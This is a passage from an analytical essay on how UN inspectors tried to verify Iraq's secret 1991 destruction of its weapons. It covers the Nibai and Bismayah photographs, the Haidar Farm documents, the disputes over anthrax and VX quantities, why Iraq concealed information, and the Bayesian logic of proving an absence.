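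Iraq had not got rid of all its records of the destruction, however, so the 1997 letter was at least partly untrue. Iraq offered UNSCOM a document to support one of its accounts of how it had destroyed the weapons. After the invasion, the CIA also learned that Iraq had hidden papers on the use and destruction of its Scud missile propellant. These papers would have supported Iraq's claim to have destroyed the propellant, but they would also have revealed that before 1991 Iraq had made its own oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn.

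Butler was therefore right in 1998 that relevant records still existed. An adverse inference in the propellant case would have been half right, because the papers would have harmed Iraq by exposing an old production programme but helped it on the question of what it still had.

Iraq did not destroy everything in the summer of 1991. UNSCOM found that Iraqis had hidden some items already marked for destruction, such as tooling for making banned missiles, and had supposedly destroyed them later. At least three missiles were also left intact that summer. Even a perfect record of the July 1991 destruction would have left inspectors with questions about these items and missiles.

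Amir al-Sa'adi, a presidential adviser who later became Iraq's main spokesman on the inspections, told the Iraq Survey Group that the decision to destroy the weapons secretly had harmed Iraq as badly as the decision to invade Kuwait.

### The evidence that was left

After Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992, inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened from the remains. Iraqi teams had blown up missiles and warheads and buried them in the desert, and melted down some other items. Metal fragments usually survive an explosion, so inspectors could look for the burial sites and examine the pieces.

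Inspectors could tell from fragments that a weapon had been destroyed, but not when, and they could count the destroyed weapons reliably only if nobody had disturbed the fragments. UNSCOM found that even after March 1992 Iraq had planted, moved and removed pieces of weapons at some of the sites. Inspectors could therefore no longer assume that a piece of warhead in the ground had been there since 1991, or that the weapon had been destroyed at that spot.

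Liquids were harder to account for. UNMOVIC reported that inspectors had the most trouble establishing the quantities of chemical and biological agents, their ingredients and missile fuel, and the dates on which Iraq got rid of them. The long arguments over anthrax and VX were largely about these quantities, which Braut-Hegghammer thinks nobody will ever be able to verify.

Inspectors could also interview the people who had taken part in the destruction. If several witnesses separately give the same account, their agreement is normally good evidence, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. This holds only if they have not rehearsed their accounts.

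UNSCOM had access to aerial photographs that Iraq could not alter, some taken in 1991, and could compare them with the dates and places in Iraq's account. The photographs could contradict a claim that something had happened at a particular place on a particular day, but they could not establish what was inside a warhead or how many litres of agent Iraq had poured out.

### Nibai and Bismayah

Iraq declared that fifteen special warheads had arrived at a site called Nibai at ten in the evening on 8 July 1991, and that it had destroyed them there the next day. They would have been a third of the special warheads it had kept back. Iraq also produced a document to support this account. UNSCOM then checked a photograph of Nibai from 9 July and found no warheads and no sign of destruction at the declared place.

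The second false account concerned missile launchers. Iraq said it had destroyed some of them at Bismayah in July 1991, and showed UNSCOM's experts where. The experts marked the spots with crosses visible from the air so that they could find the same ground in older photographs. They saw no destruction under way there in the photographs from July 1991. Iraq then said it had destroyed the launchers in October instead.

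UNSCOM asked why Iraq had taken six years to say so. The July date may have been useful because it fitted the story that Iraq had promptly issued a single order and carried it out at once. To give an October date, Iraq would have had to admit that somebody had gone on hiding the launchers for another three months, even after the Security Council passed a second resolution on 15 August 1991 demanding that Iraq stop concealing its equipment.

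Neither discovery showed that Iraq still had the weapons. Iraq revised its account of Bismayah to say that the destruction took place later than it first claimed, and something similar could have been true of the warheads at Nibai. But the photographs did show that Iraq was willing to give a false date and, at Nibai, to support a false account with a document.

The Bismayah case also made Iraq's witnesses less credible. UNSCOM learned that until August 1997 Iraq had been coaching UNSCOM's interviewees to support the July story. Once UNSCOM knew this, agreement among Iraqi witnesses was much weaker evidence, even when they were telling the truth.

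Some of Iraq's claims about the weapons it destroyed secretly in 1991 were false, but UNSCOM reported that others had proved correct when it checked them. It could not tell beforehand which claims were correct, so it had to check each one separately, and for many it had no photograph. In June 1996, Iraq agreed that verifying the unilateral destruction was a priority. UNSCOM maintained that it could not certify the destruction with confidence until Iraq gave a full account of who had decided what and what they had then done.

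### The documents from Haidar Farm

Iraq handed over the largest collection of surviving papers in August 1995, after Kamel's defection. Iraq said that he had hidden them on his chicken farm, Haidar Farm, but the Iraq Survey Group later established that this was untrue.

After Iraq's first declaration in April 1991, Kamel had ordered the weapons establishments to hand their technical papers to the security services. Security officers took the papers away by the truckload that April and May. They hid them for the next four years, mostly in houses in Baghdad, although some of the nuclear papers travelled for a time between Baghdad and western Iraq in a railway wagon.

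When Kamel defected, Saddam's son Qusay questioned the colonel in charge of the collection. The colonel was then ordered to take it to a farm west of Baghdad, and later to burn it. His men had been burning papers for nearly two days, and had destroyed about a quarter of them, when new orders came to move the rest. They drove through the night and finished unloading at Kamel's farm by seven in the morning.

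Rolf Ekéus, then head of UNSCOM, was about an hour from leaving Baghdad to interview Kamel in Jordan when Iraqi officials invited him to see the boxes they had found. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top, as if somebody had just thrown dirt over the boxes.

The CIA's review of 2004 called the handover a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and concluded that major concealment ended in 1995. But the Iraq Survey Group reported that the original plan was to burn all the papers, until somebody thought of using them to incriminate Kamel. Both may be right if Iraq's leaders changed their minds once they realised how much Kamel could tell the inspectors. The difficulty for Ekéus was that Iraq had handed over genuine papers with a false explanation.

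The papers were also less useful to Iraq than their volume suggests. They included research reports, plans, photographs and videotapes, from which inspectors could learn how Iraq had developed its weapons, and UNMOVIC thought they gave considerable insight into what the programmes had achieved. But Kamel had collected them in the spring of 1991, before the destruction began, so most of them could not have shown what happened to the weapons afterwards.

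In November 1995 Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told Saddam that it was now proven that Iraq had produced 200 biological bombs, "and we must prove that they have been destroyed."

The government then tried to collect the papers its scientists still had. In 1996 it made them sign an agreement to hand over any weapons documents in their homes or face possible execution. The next year the minister in charge of military industry had his employees certify that they had none, again under threat of death. They surrendered rooms full of documents, which his ministry passed to the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors. He told the Iraq Survey Group that he was unsure what the office had done with the documents.

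The threat may have been counterproductive. An employee who found a forgotten box in 1998 would have had to admit that the statement he had signed was false, and burning the box would have been safer.

### Why Iraq did not give a full account later

When American interrogators asked Saddam about this after his capture, he conceded, according to Braut-Hegghammer, that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When they asked whether it had also been a mistake not to disclose everything, he said only that this was a very good question. Scholars have since proposed several answers, based partly on recordings and files that American forces captured.

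The best-known explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to suspect that he still had the weapons. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he thought that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's ground offensives in the 1980s and that fear of his arsenal had kept the coalition from marching further in 1991. In one heading of its report, the Iraq Survey Group wrote, in effect, that such weapons deter enemies whether they are "Real or Imagined".

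*Sanctions with Inspectors* rejects this explanation, saying that the captured records contain no new evidence for it. But Saddam might not have discussed such a bluff on tape, since it would have worked better if his own officials believed it. A stronger objection is that from March 1992 his government kept telling the world that the weapons were gone.

Braut-Hegghammer adds that UN inspectors had privately suggested the theory to the US and British governments in 1992, before the evidence usually cited for it emerged. Some of the same people took part in the investigation after the invasion, so its 2004 conclusion was not quite independent.

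The Iraq Survey Group had stronger evidence for a related claim, that Saddam wanted to be able to rebuild his arsenal one day. His secretary recalled that the scientists were told in 1991 to preserve the plans in their minds, and Aziz said that Saddam preferred this to keeping documents that inspectors might find. A government with this aim would destroy weapons and papers while keeping its experts employed, much as Iraq did.

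The CIA had reached a similar view in October 1991, judging that Iraq was obstructing inspectors more to preserve its future options than for fear of revealing its past. Braut-Hegghammer considers that judgement sensible for its time, but says the agency never seriously revisited it as Iraq's behaviour changed. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, took part in the cover-up and at first assumed that Saddam meant to restart the nuclear programme. By 1993 he thought the deceptions had become more of a reaction to foreign pressure.

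Other scholars attribute Iraq's unconvincing account of the destruction to Saddam's fear for his safety. His security services had hidden the weapons and, according to Braut-Hegghammer, had carried out much of the destruction. Because the same services protected him from coups and assassins, Iraqi officials would not implicate them in any declaration, and so could not explain convincingly how the weapons had disappeared. The officials also had crimes to hide, because Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and they talked privately about the Nuremberg trials.

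War on the Rocks pairs her work with that of Gregory Koblentz, who attributes Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the late 1990s to fear for Saddam's safety. After the handover at Haidar Farm, UNSCOM concluded that the government's leaders had organised the concealment, and it began inspecting places connected with them, including Saddam's palaces. Meanwhile the American secretary of state called publicly for a change of government in Iraq, and in October 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam official policy. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep foreigners away from his guards and residences, whether or not weapons were hidden there.

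Koblentz therefore disagrees with those who think Saddam cultivated doubt on purpose. He argues that the doubt was a side effect of protecting the regime. This explains well why Iraq refused access to particular sites, but it explains much less well why Iraq denied its biological weapons until 1995, before UNSCOM had turned its attention to the palaces.

Saddam's subordinates caused some of the trouble. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for an earlier seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, says that Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. She found that some ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe the order was genuine. Some employees hid valuable papers, such as centrifuge designs, in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the government to fall. Senior officials even doubted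 Saddam when he told them that Iraq had no weapons. Saddam therefore had less power to obtain documents from his own government than some outsiders assumed.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the article behind her talk, describes both this disobedience and a problem the leadership faced even when everyone obeyed. The sanctions would stay if Iraq kept denying its past programmes, but revealing more would prove that its earlier declarations had been false, and the sanctions would probably stay anyway.

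In the spring of 1995, when UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological programme, Iraq's leaders argued over whether to admit it. Aziz wanted to, because Russia and France could not defend Iraq while the gap in its account was so large. Kamel objected that an admission would reopen every file, because Iraq had hidden the biological work among its chemical declarations. Their compromise was the implausible account of July 1995, in which Iraq admitted making biological agents but not putting them into weapons.

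What followed Kamel's defection suggests that he was right about the risk. Iraq admitted far more than before, but the CIA's review found that the new information strengthened the West's view of Iraq as an efficient deceiver. *Sanctions with Inspectors* places much of the blame on the governments applying the pressure. A threat of punishment persuades a state to comply only if the state believes that complying will end the punishment. Ekéus later said that lifting sanctions was politically untenable for American leaders. The chapter criticises Braut-Hegghammer for attributing too much to mismanagement inside Iraq and too little to those governments.

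They differ mostly in emphasis, since both think Iraqi officials feared the consequences of an admission. This explanation has the best evidence for the years before 1996, because officials gave it to one another in private at the time. By contrast, much of the evidence about Saddam's plans to rebuild comes from prisoners who recalled his remarks years later and had often only inferred his intentions from them. Fear of admissions doesn't explain everything, because by 1996 Iraq had confessed to the worst of its past programmes. Koblentz's explanation better fits the quarrels over palaces and bodyguards that followed.

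The fear returned in early 2002, when Iraqi officials considered publishing their past declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Braut-Hegghammer read their correspondence about why they could not. They worried about exposing former suppliers, giving away military details of their missiles and breaking treaties against spreading weapons knowledge, but nobody objected that publication would expose an active programme.

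Iraqi officials left some historical information out of the December 2002 declaration, although Iraq had already given it to the UN, because they feared someone would present it as a new violation. This may be why the table of growth media was missing, though the account of these omissions does not mention that table. Officials also ordered staff at inspection sites never to use the words "nerve gas" in any communication. Iraq had no nerve gas, but foreign governments took such precautions as signs that it was removing evidence.

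Braut-Hegghammer thinks the proposals al-Sa'adi and his colleagues made in early 2003 could still have settled the remaining questions about 1991 in substance, though not completely.

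## The difference between unaccounted for and still existing

Most of the questions about 1991 that were still open in early 2003 concerned quantities. Inspectors approached them with a material balance, which compares what a state made or imported with what it used, destroyed or still holds. Any difference is unaccounted for.

A hospital pharmacy keeps the same kind of account for morphine. Suppose it received 1,000 ampoules last year, nurses signed for 900, and 60 are on the shelf. The other 40 are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen them, but nurses may also have used them in emergencies and forgotten to sign, or a porter may have dropped a box. Nobody can tell from the subtraction which of these happened.

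Unlike the pharmacist, who knows how many ampoules arrived, inspectors in Iraq often had to estimate the starting figure, because Iraq had made its own agents and said that it had destroyed many of the production records. They worked out how much Iraq could have made with its equipment and ingredients, and compared that with what it had declared. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed agent it denied making, so the whole difference remained a possible stock. Uncertainty about how much a factory had produced in 1990 therefore became suspicion about what Iraq was hiding in 2003.

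Errors in a material balance can go in either direction. UNMOVIC noted that inspectors had destroyed more thionyl chloride, which is used to make nerve agents, than Iraq had declared available, so at least one of the figures was wrong. The same kind of error can also produce a positive remainder, which is much easier to mistake for a hidden stock.

### The working document of 6 March 2003

UNMOVIC set out its remaining questions in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*. Its staff began with two lists from early 1999, one by UNSCOM and one by a UN panel, and checked them against the archives, Iraq's newer declarations, intelligence reports and information from suppliers. They identified about 100 unresolved issues and grouped them into 29 clusters: five on missiles, six on munitions, seven on chemical weapons and eleven on biological weapons. For each cluster they gave Iraq's statements, UNSCOM's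 findings and their own assessment, then listed actions Iraq could take.

UNMOVIC believed that the Council had required precise tasks in Resolution 1284 to protect Iraq against "moving of the goalposts", where inspectors ask for more evidence once Iraq has supplied what they first wanted. It admitted that describing a question precisely was generally easier than listing every way to answer it. For many of the actions it listed, UNMOVIC asked for "credible evidence" without specifying how much would be enough.

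Iraq had some reason to want this protection. By November 1997 UNSCOM was satisfied that it had accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. In 2003 UNMOVIC reopened the question of 14 missiles that UNSCOM had already counted as gone. Iraq said it had used them as targets in a project to develop missile interception, but UNMOVIC reasonably doubted that Iraq would have used such valuable weapons that way. The available data confirmed only a very small number of the launches, so UNMOVIC could not rule out that Iraq had kept some of the missiles.

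Thorough destruction made it harder to account for Iraq's missiles. Inspectors could not find about 50 warheads among the remains of those Iraq said it had destroyed, and UNMOVIC wrote that Iraq might have kept them for a banned missile force. Iraq had also destroyed engine parts, including pumps, so completely that nobody could count them. UNMOVIC asked for the melted remains, which Iraq could supply if it still had them, but the metal might not show how many pumps had gone into it.

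### How the anthrax estimate grew

Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax: 20 in 1989, 8,425 in 1990 and none in 1991. A 1990 annual report from Al Hakam, the main biological weapons plant, supported the figure for that year, and inspectors thought the report was credible. They had no such report for 1989 or 1991.

UNSCOM made two estimates of how much anthrax Iraq could have produced. The first, based on the available fermenters (the temperature-controlled tanks in which the bacteria grow), was 22,000 to 39,000 litres. The second, based on the growth medium unaccounted for, was 15,000 to 25,000 litres. This was roughly the amount Iraq had declared plus the 6,000 to 16,000 litres that the medium could have produced.

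These estimates describe what was possible and are not evidence that anyone made the additional anthrax. The fermenter estimate assumes that Iraq used its equipment far more than it said, and the growth-medium estimate assumes that the missing medium was used to make agent and was not lost, spoiled or stolen.

UNMOVIC had better evidence for a smaller figure. It said it had "credible information" from an undisclosed source that Iraq's total stock of biological agent at the time of the Gulf War was 7,000 litres larger than Iraq had declared. It thought the extra agent was most likely all anthrax, and its other evidence pointed to production in January 1991.

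Iraq had been converting aircraft fuel tanks to spray biological agent. The twelve tanks it planned would have held more than 24,000 litres in total, but Iraq said it had only about 3,400 litres of anthrax left after filling its bombs and warheads. UNMOVIC therefore found it implausible that Iraq had stopped making anthrax at the end of 1990.

UNSCOM had also found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant at Daura, where Iraq denied ever making it. The Al Hakam report indicated that Daura had made no anthrax in 1990, so UNMOVIC thought the plant had probably made it in the first two weeks of January 1991. A senior scientist at the plant said the fermenters had been running then, but he could not say what they were producing.

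UNMOVIC calculated that the fermenters at Daura and Al Hakam could together have made about 7,000 litres of anthrax in those two weeks. This would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, a component of the growth medium, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen.

The anthrax traces and the scientist's testimony were good reasons to doubt Iraq's declaration, and so was the undisclosed information if it was reliable. The calculations about fermenters and yeast extract are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show only that Iraq could have made the 7,000 litres. Elsewhere in the document, UNMOVIC describes its fermenter estimates as maximum amounts.

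The accounting for growth medium was too imprecise to show whether Iraq had used the 140 kilograms of yeast extract to grow anthrax or had lost it. Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of medium, and UNMOVIC could account for all but a few per cent of what it knew Iraq had acquired. The 140 kilograms was only about a third of one per cent of the imports, and it was within the margin of uncertainty for yeast extract itself.

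In its cluster on bacterial agents, UNMOVIC decided that asking Iraq further questions about yeast extract was "unwarranted", because the answers were unlikely to make the figures more precise. Yet in the anthrax cluster, it still asked Iraq to explain the "unaccounted for bacterial growth media".

The same account was more useful for botulinum toxin, another of Iraq's biological agents. The fermenters could have produced 7,000 litres more of the toxin than Iraq declared, but UNMOVIC said this was unlikely because too little medium was missing. A material balance can help rule out production that needs a large amount of some ingredient, but it helps much less with anthrax, which needs so little medium.

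### The "strong presumption" that anthrax remained

To judge whether undeclared anthrax production in 1991 could have left a stock in 2003, UNMOVIC had to consider what Iraq had done with the anthrax. Iraq said it had kept its bulk agent at Al Hakam throughout the war and destroyed it there in July and August 1991. UNSCOM had found live anthrax at the disposal site, so Iraq had dumped at least some there, but the samples did not establish how much or when.

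UNMOVIC doubted this account. Iraq had ordered its weapons plants to move dangerous materials elsewhere before the war, and the agent was the most valuable thing at Al Hakam. If bombs had hit it there, anthrax might have spread as far as Baghdad. UNMOVIC also had information, again undisclosed, that Iraq had stored about 21,000 litres of biological agent away from the plant, about half of it anthrax.

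Iraq was unlikely to have brought the anthrax back to Al Hakam to destroy it. In June 1991 staff there were busy removing signs of the weapons programme because they expected inspectors at any time. UNMOVIC concluded that the destruction Iraq described had very probably not taken place, and stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax "was not destroyed and may still exist".

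The evidence supports the conclusion about Al Hakam much better than it supports the presumption. Even if Iraq did not destroy the anthrax at Al Hakam, it might have destroyed it elsewhere. Officials who feared inspectors would find anthrax at the plant had good reason to get rid of it wherever it was, and in July they were under orders to do so. UNMOVIC did allow that the destruction might have happened later than declared, and asked Iraq for proof if it had. It also wrote only that the anthrax "may" exist. But less than six weeks earlier Blix had told the Council that presumptions do not solve the problem, and Colin Powell had since cited the missing anthrax in his February speech to the Council.

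### Rihab Taha's account of what happened to it

Rihab Taha, the British-educated microbiologist who had run Al Hakam, gave the Iraq Survey Group a different account when American forces detained her after the invasion. According to Fox News (2005), she said her staff took anthrax from Al Hakam in April 1991 and stored it in a bungalow near Saddam's palace at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad. Later that year they treated it with chemicals to deactivate it and dumped it on land surrounded by barracks of the Special Republican Guard. Rod Barton, a former UN inspector who took part in the interrogations, dated the dumping to July, when the order came to destroy all biological agents.

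Taha and other Iraqi officials had denied for years that this anthrax existed. According to the Iraq Survey Group, they said they had not declared the disposal mainly because they were afraid to tell the government that they had left anthrax within sight of a presidential palace. Taha could still have told inspectors in early 2003 but did not.

If her account is true, UNMOVIC was right that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had lied about where it went, but the anthrax no longer existed. Barton told an Australian broadcaster, "We knew there was a lie, but we jumped to the wrong conclusions."

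Iraq might have lied about the anthrax because it had kept some, or because it had disposed of it in a way that somebody was afraid to admit. Even if inspectors proved the lie, they could not tell which explanation was true without evidence about the anthrax itself, such as signs that somebody was still guarding it or remains where it had been dumped.

Taha's account is plausible, though it rests mainly on testimony. She was a prisoner with an interest in persuading her captors that she was hiding nothing. But she no longer had to fear Saddam, and her story explains why the declared destruction at Al Hakam looked wrong. It does not fit UNMOVIC's reconstruction exactly, because UNMOVIC thought Iraq had moved its bulk agent away from the plant before the war, not in April. According to Fox News, UNMOVIC called her disclosure "perhaps the most significant new information" on biological weapons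 and suggested testing the ground at Radwaniyah.

The Iraq Survey Group also collected accounts of other disposal sites. It judged that three tons of anthrax destroyed at Al Aziziyah were part of the undeclared amount. An Iraqi who had worked on biological agents said that one of Taha's assistants had told UN inspectors in early 1997 about dumping tanks of anthrax in the desert near Nibai in July 1991. These accounts could all be true, since Iraq could have used several sites, but nobody could calculate a reliable total from them.

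The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept hiding biological weapons, but it concluded only that Iraq had probably destroyed the bulk agent. It did not settle where the extra anthrax had come from, writing only that Daura had "possibly" produced some.

Even with Saddam's government gone and its scientists in custody, the Iraq Survey Group could not establish what had happened to everything. By 1990 Iraq had at least 47 mobile tanks that could store agent or be converted into fermenters. Iraq had reported destroying 24, and the group established that two more had been destroyed. At least 21 were still unaccounted for, and the group said they would be useful to a future weapons programme "if indeed" they still existed.

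### VX and the limits of measurement

Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of the nerve agent VX, with 2.4 tonnes made in trials up to May 1988 and 1.5 tonnes in a batch begun in April 1990. It said that both lots had deteriorated quickly and that it had disposed of the first in 1988 and the second in the summer of 1991. UNSCOM took samples where Iraq said it had dumped the VX and found chemicals left by its decay, but the samples did not show how much had been there.

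In February 2003, Iraq proposed to measure the dumped VX. UNMOVIC pointed out that even if scientists confirmed that Iraq had dumped 1.5 tonnes at the site, inspectors would still not know whether the VX made in 1990 had been pure and stable enough to store, or whether Iraq had kept the ingredients to make more.

How long Iraq could store its VX depended on how it had made it. One method had about half as many steps as the best alternative, but its product had to be used within one to eight weeks, which would have been adequate in a war. The longer method gave a purer agent which, with a stabiliser to slow its decay, might still have been usable in 2003. Iraqi chemists had made small amounts of pure VX this way, but UNMOVIC doubted that they had made a significant quantity before the Gulf War.

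Some of the evidence against Iraq's account did not depend on missing records. Iraq said it had used only a few grams of stabiliser, but inspectors found stabiliser spread so widely and deeply in the ground that Iraq must have used far more. Iraq had also offered stock lists from the end of 1990 to show that it had no VX left then. By Iraq's own account these lists were incomplete, because, as UNMOVIC pointed out, they did not include the 1.5 tonnes that Iraq said it did not destroy until the following summer.

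Some of the other evidence was less clear. In 1998 one set of tests on fragments of missile warheads found traces of decayed VX and a stabiliser, although Iraq said it had never put VX in missiles. In a second set, one laboratory found a chemical that might have come from a nerve agent or, some experts thought, a detergent. Two others found no sign of nerve agent.

UNMOVIC found significant gaps in Iraq's account of every key precursor, the chemicals from which it had made VX. Iraq said bombing had destroyed several of them, one had spoiled in poor storage, and Iraq itself had destroyed another without inspectors present. Iraq had offered to measure that last chemical, known as "Iraqi choline", where it had been dumped. UNMOVIC replied that Iraq might still have the two substances from which choline is made.

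Iraqi chemists had found that an intermediate product, one step short of VX, lasted eight months with practically no deterioration, and they had recommended making a strategic stock of it. Inspectors therefore had good reason to ask about ingredients as well as finished agent. But Iraq had little chance of accounting for every barrel of chemicals lost in a bombed factory. Iraq's proposal would not have settled whether it had VX, but it was an attempt to answer a question about quantity that UNSCOM had left open. An Iraqi official could easily have taken the reply as another change in what the inspectors wanted.

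### Which requests Iraq could have met

The table shows whether Iraq could have met some of UNMOVIC's requests if it had no banned weapons or agent left. It allows for the possibility that Iraq had lied about its past.

| What UNMOVIC asked for | Could Iraq have supplied it with no stock left? |
| --- | --- |
| Remaining anthrax | No. There would have been none to hand over. |
| Evidence that Iraq had destroyed its anthrax | Partly. On Taha's account, her staff could have taken inspectors to Radwaniyah, but only by admitting that the declaration was false. |
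| An explanation for the anthrax traces at Daura | Yes, if staff had made anthrax there and were willing to say so. Otherwise they might not have known where the traces came from. |
| Fermenter records to show that Iraq made no anthrax in January 1991 | Not if Iraq had made some. If the fermenters were idle, a log with no entries might have helped, but only if someone had kept one. |
| An explanation for the missing growth medium | Probably not to the kilogram. UNMOVIC itself expected no better figures for yeast extract. |
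| Evidence of what happened to all the VX precursors | Very unlikely for chemicals lost in bombing or destroyed without records. |
| Evidence that Iraq made no more than two batches of VX between mid-1988 and the Gulf War | Only with production records, and Iraq said it had destroyed those for 1990. |
| An explanation for one laboratory's finding on a warhead | Perhaps not, since the chemical might not have come from a nerve agent. |
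| Evidence of what became of a credit of 738,145 dinars with foreign suppliers in 1988 | Quite possibly, from bank or company records. The suppliers might also have been able to help. |

Iraq could have met several of these requests at least in part, so the difficulty of the demand does not fully explain its failure to do so. The clearest example is the inspectors' question about whether Iraq had used its credit, worth about $2.2 million, to buy undeclared equipment for making chemical weapons. Transactions of that size usually leave records in more than one country.

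Iraq could meet other requests only if it had kept evidence. It claimed to have destroyed its VX records, and to support this it gave UNSCOM handwritten notes of spoken orders to get rid of any evidence of VX. If the notes were genuine, Iraq had told the truth about why the evidence was missing, but had also shown that it destroyed that evidence deliberately. The notes could not show what the missing records had contained.

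Iraq's leaders and its scientists did not necessarily know the same things. If Taha's staff had hidden the dumping at Radwaniyah from the government, the officials negotiating with Blix could not have told him about it, however much they wanted to cooperate. The people who could have told him were more afraid of Saddam than of the inspectors. UNMOVIC addressed its requests to Iraq as a whole, and it could not tell whether an unsatisfactory answer came from a government that was hiding anthrax or one whose scientists had not told it the truth.

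UNMOVIC did not separate the requests Iraq could meet from those it perhaps could not, although it acknowledged that some questions might never have a satisfactory answer. Missing payment records were a much better reason to draw a conclusion against Iraq than a missing fermenter log was.

### Monitoring in place of missing history

UNMOVIC suggested a partial remedy for questions that nobody could answer, writing that stronger monitoring "may also provide compensation and confidence". The idea was that inspectors could leave part of the past unexplained if they could watch Iraq closely enough from then on.

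This was reasonable because some of the missing material had stopped being dangerous. UNMOVIC thought that any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would no longer be active. About 39 tonnes of an ingredient for soman, another nerve agent, were unaccounted for, but the chemical would have become unusable after twelve years in poor containers. Iraq had also studied wheat smut, a fungus that destroys crops. It could grow more within a normal harvest cycle, so UNMOVIC concluded that the old balance was "of little relevance". In such cases, Iraq's current ability to make more was what mattered, and inspectors could investigate that.

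The amounts Iraq had produced in the past could still matter indirectly. UNMOVIC wanted to know how much botulinum toxin Iraq had made because production of the toxin had taken up fermenters that could otherwise have produced anthrax. Monitoring in 2003 could not establish that amount, but it could make the amount less important.

Twice a year Iraq had to report on the activities, materials and staff of certain factories and laboratories, and inspectors compared these reports with what they saw. The UN also had to be notified of imports that Iraq might use for weapons. For example, Iraq could make most kinds of equipment for producing chemical agents, but it had to import the corrosion-resistant metal sheets. A hidden store of VX ingredients would have been of limited use without a plant to process them, and UNMOVIC had found no such plant.

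Monitoring could do much less about a finished stock that lasts, so it was weakest on anthrax, the substance that worried UNMOVIC most. UNMOVIC thought liquid anthrax could survive for fifteen years in proper storage, and dried anthrax indefinitely. Iraq could keep such a stock without running a factory or importing anything. Inspectors might notice people preparing to use it, but they could infer little about a sealed tank elsewhere from finding nothing suspicious at a fermenter.

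Iraq might also have been able to avoid some of the monitoring by making its own growth medium. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraqi scientists had developed one from milk and maize by-products, which inspectors could not track as they tracked imported medium. Taha admitted that it could have been used for this purpose. The group thought the medium could probably have been used to grow anthrax, but found no direct evidence that Iraq had used it to produce any after 1991.

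UNMOVIC could not begin a material balance for 1998 to 2002, when there were no inspectors in Iraq, because Iraq said it had done nothing prohibited and so declared no quantities. UNMOVIC asked for the employment records of people who had worked on the old weapons programmes, private interviews with some of them, and the names of suppliers. It also wanted to check road and rail traffic, since several governments had reported that Iraq was making biological agents in trucks. A government with no secret programme could have supplied most of this, although employment records would show only where people officially worked. UNMOVIC thought this evidence would increase confidence that Iraq had left no significant gaps, but did not expect "full certainty", even with inspections and monitoring.

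Monitoring could compensate for gaps in the historical record only if the Council accepted that some questions might stay open. That was easier under Resolution 1284, which called for progress on the key tasks, than under Resolution 687, which called for complete disarmament. Even so, the Council would have had to decide whether it could accept not knowing what had happened to 10,000 litres of anthrax.

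## Whether an absence can be proved

Blix refused to accept that Iraq "cannot prove the negative" as a reason to close files. Taken literally, the common saying that nobody can prove a negative is false. Mathematicians have proved that there is no largest prime number, and anyone can open a fridge and see that there is no milk in it. But some negative claims are much harder to support than others. An inspector needs different evidence to determine whether there is a banned weapon in a particular building, whether there is one anywhere in Iraq, and whether Iraq ever made one.

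### Absence from a place, a country and the past

Absence is easiest to show in a bounded place, because inspectors can search all of it. The British navy swept the North Corfu Channel, off Albania, in October 1944 and checked it again in January and February 1945, and found no mines. On 22 October 1946 two British warships struck mines there, and three weeks later the navy discovered a minefield.

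Britain blamed Albania, which suggested that someone might have laid the minefield after the explosions. The International Court of Justice, in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), rejected this suggestion, partly because earlier sweeps had found no mines. If Albania was right, the two ships had hit, close together, at least two other similar mines that every sweep had missed. The judges found this too improbable to accept.

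The sweeps of the Corfu Channel were good evidence because the navy knew the channel's limits and used a method designed to find moored mines. But they only showed that the channel was clear at the time, and an old search is reliable only if someone has watched the place since. By October 1946 the channel was no longer clear, and the squadron that sailed through it had taken no special precautions.

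Iraq covers about 438,000 square kilometres, and the 10,000 litres of anthrax that UNMOVIC thought might still exist would fit in a garage. Inspectors cannot search every building, so they choose the likeliest places, and finding nothing there leaves some chance that the anthrax is elsewhere. The absence of a uranium enrichment plant is easier to establish than the absence of a sealed tank, because a plant needs buildings, electricity, trained staff and imported parts.

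If the claim is that something never happened, there may be nowhere to search. Inspectors who arrived later had to rely on traces to judge whether Iraq had made anthrax in the first two weeks of January 1991. One way to support such a claim is to prove something incompatible with the event. A woman accused of robbing a bank in Leeds can show that she spent that day in a hospital in Rome. Another way is to show that the event would have left traces and that they are missing. UNMOVIC did this when it judged that Iraq had probably not made much undeclared botulinum toxin, because too little growth medium had disappeared. Both get harder with time, as people forget things and throw papers away.

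### What an empty search is worth

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the belief should not change.

Imagine 1,000 governments in Iraq's position, of which 900 have a hidden stock of weapons and 100 have none. Someone who knows only this should be 90% confident that any one of them has a stock. Inspectors search all 1,000 countries, with a 50% chance of finding a stock where there is one. They find nothing in 450 of the 900 countries with a stock and nothing in any of the 100 without one. Of the 550 countries where they find nothing, 450 have a stock, so an empty search should lower confidence that a country has one only from 90% to 82%.

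If the inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a stock, they miss only 90 of the 900. There are then 190 empty searches and a stock in 47% of them. With a 99% chance they miss nine, and the figure falls to about 8%. Writing *p* for the starting belief and *d* for the chance of finding a stock that exists, the belief after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

The table gives the result for three starting beliefs. The numbers are invented to show how the rule works and are not estimates for Iraq.

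| Belief before the search that a stock exists | After an empty search with a 50% chance of finding it | With a 90% chance | With a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% | 50% |

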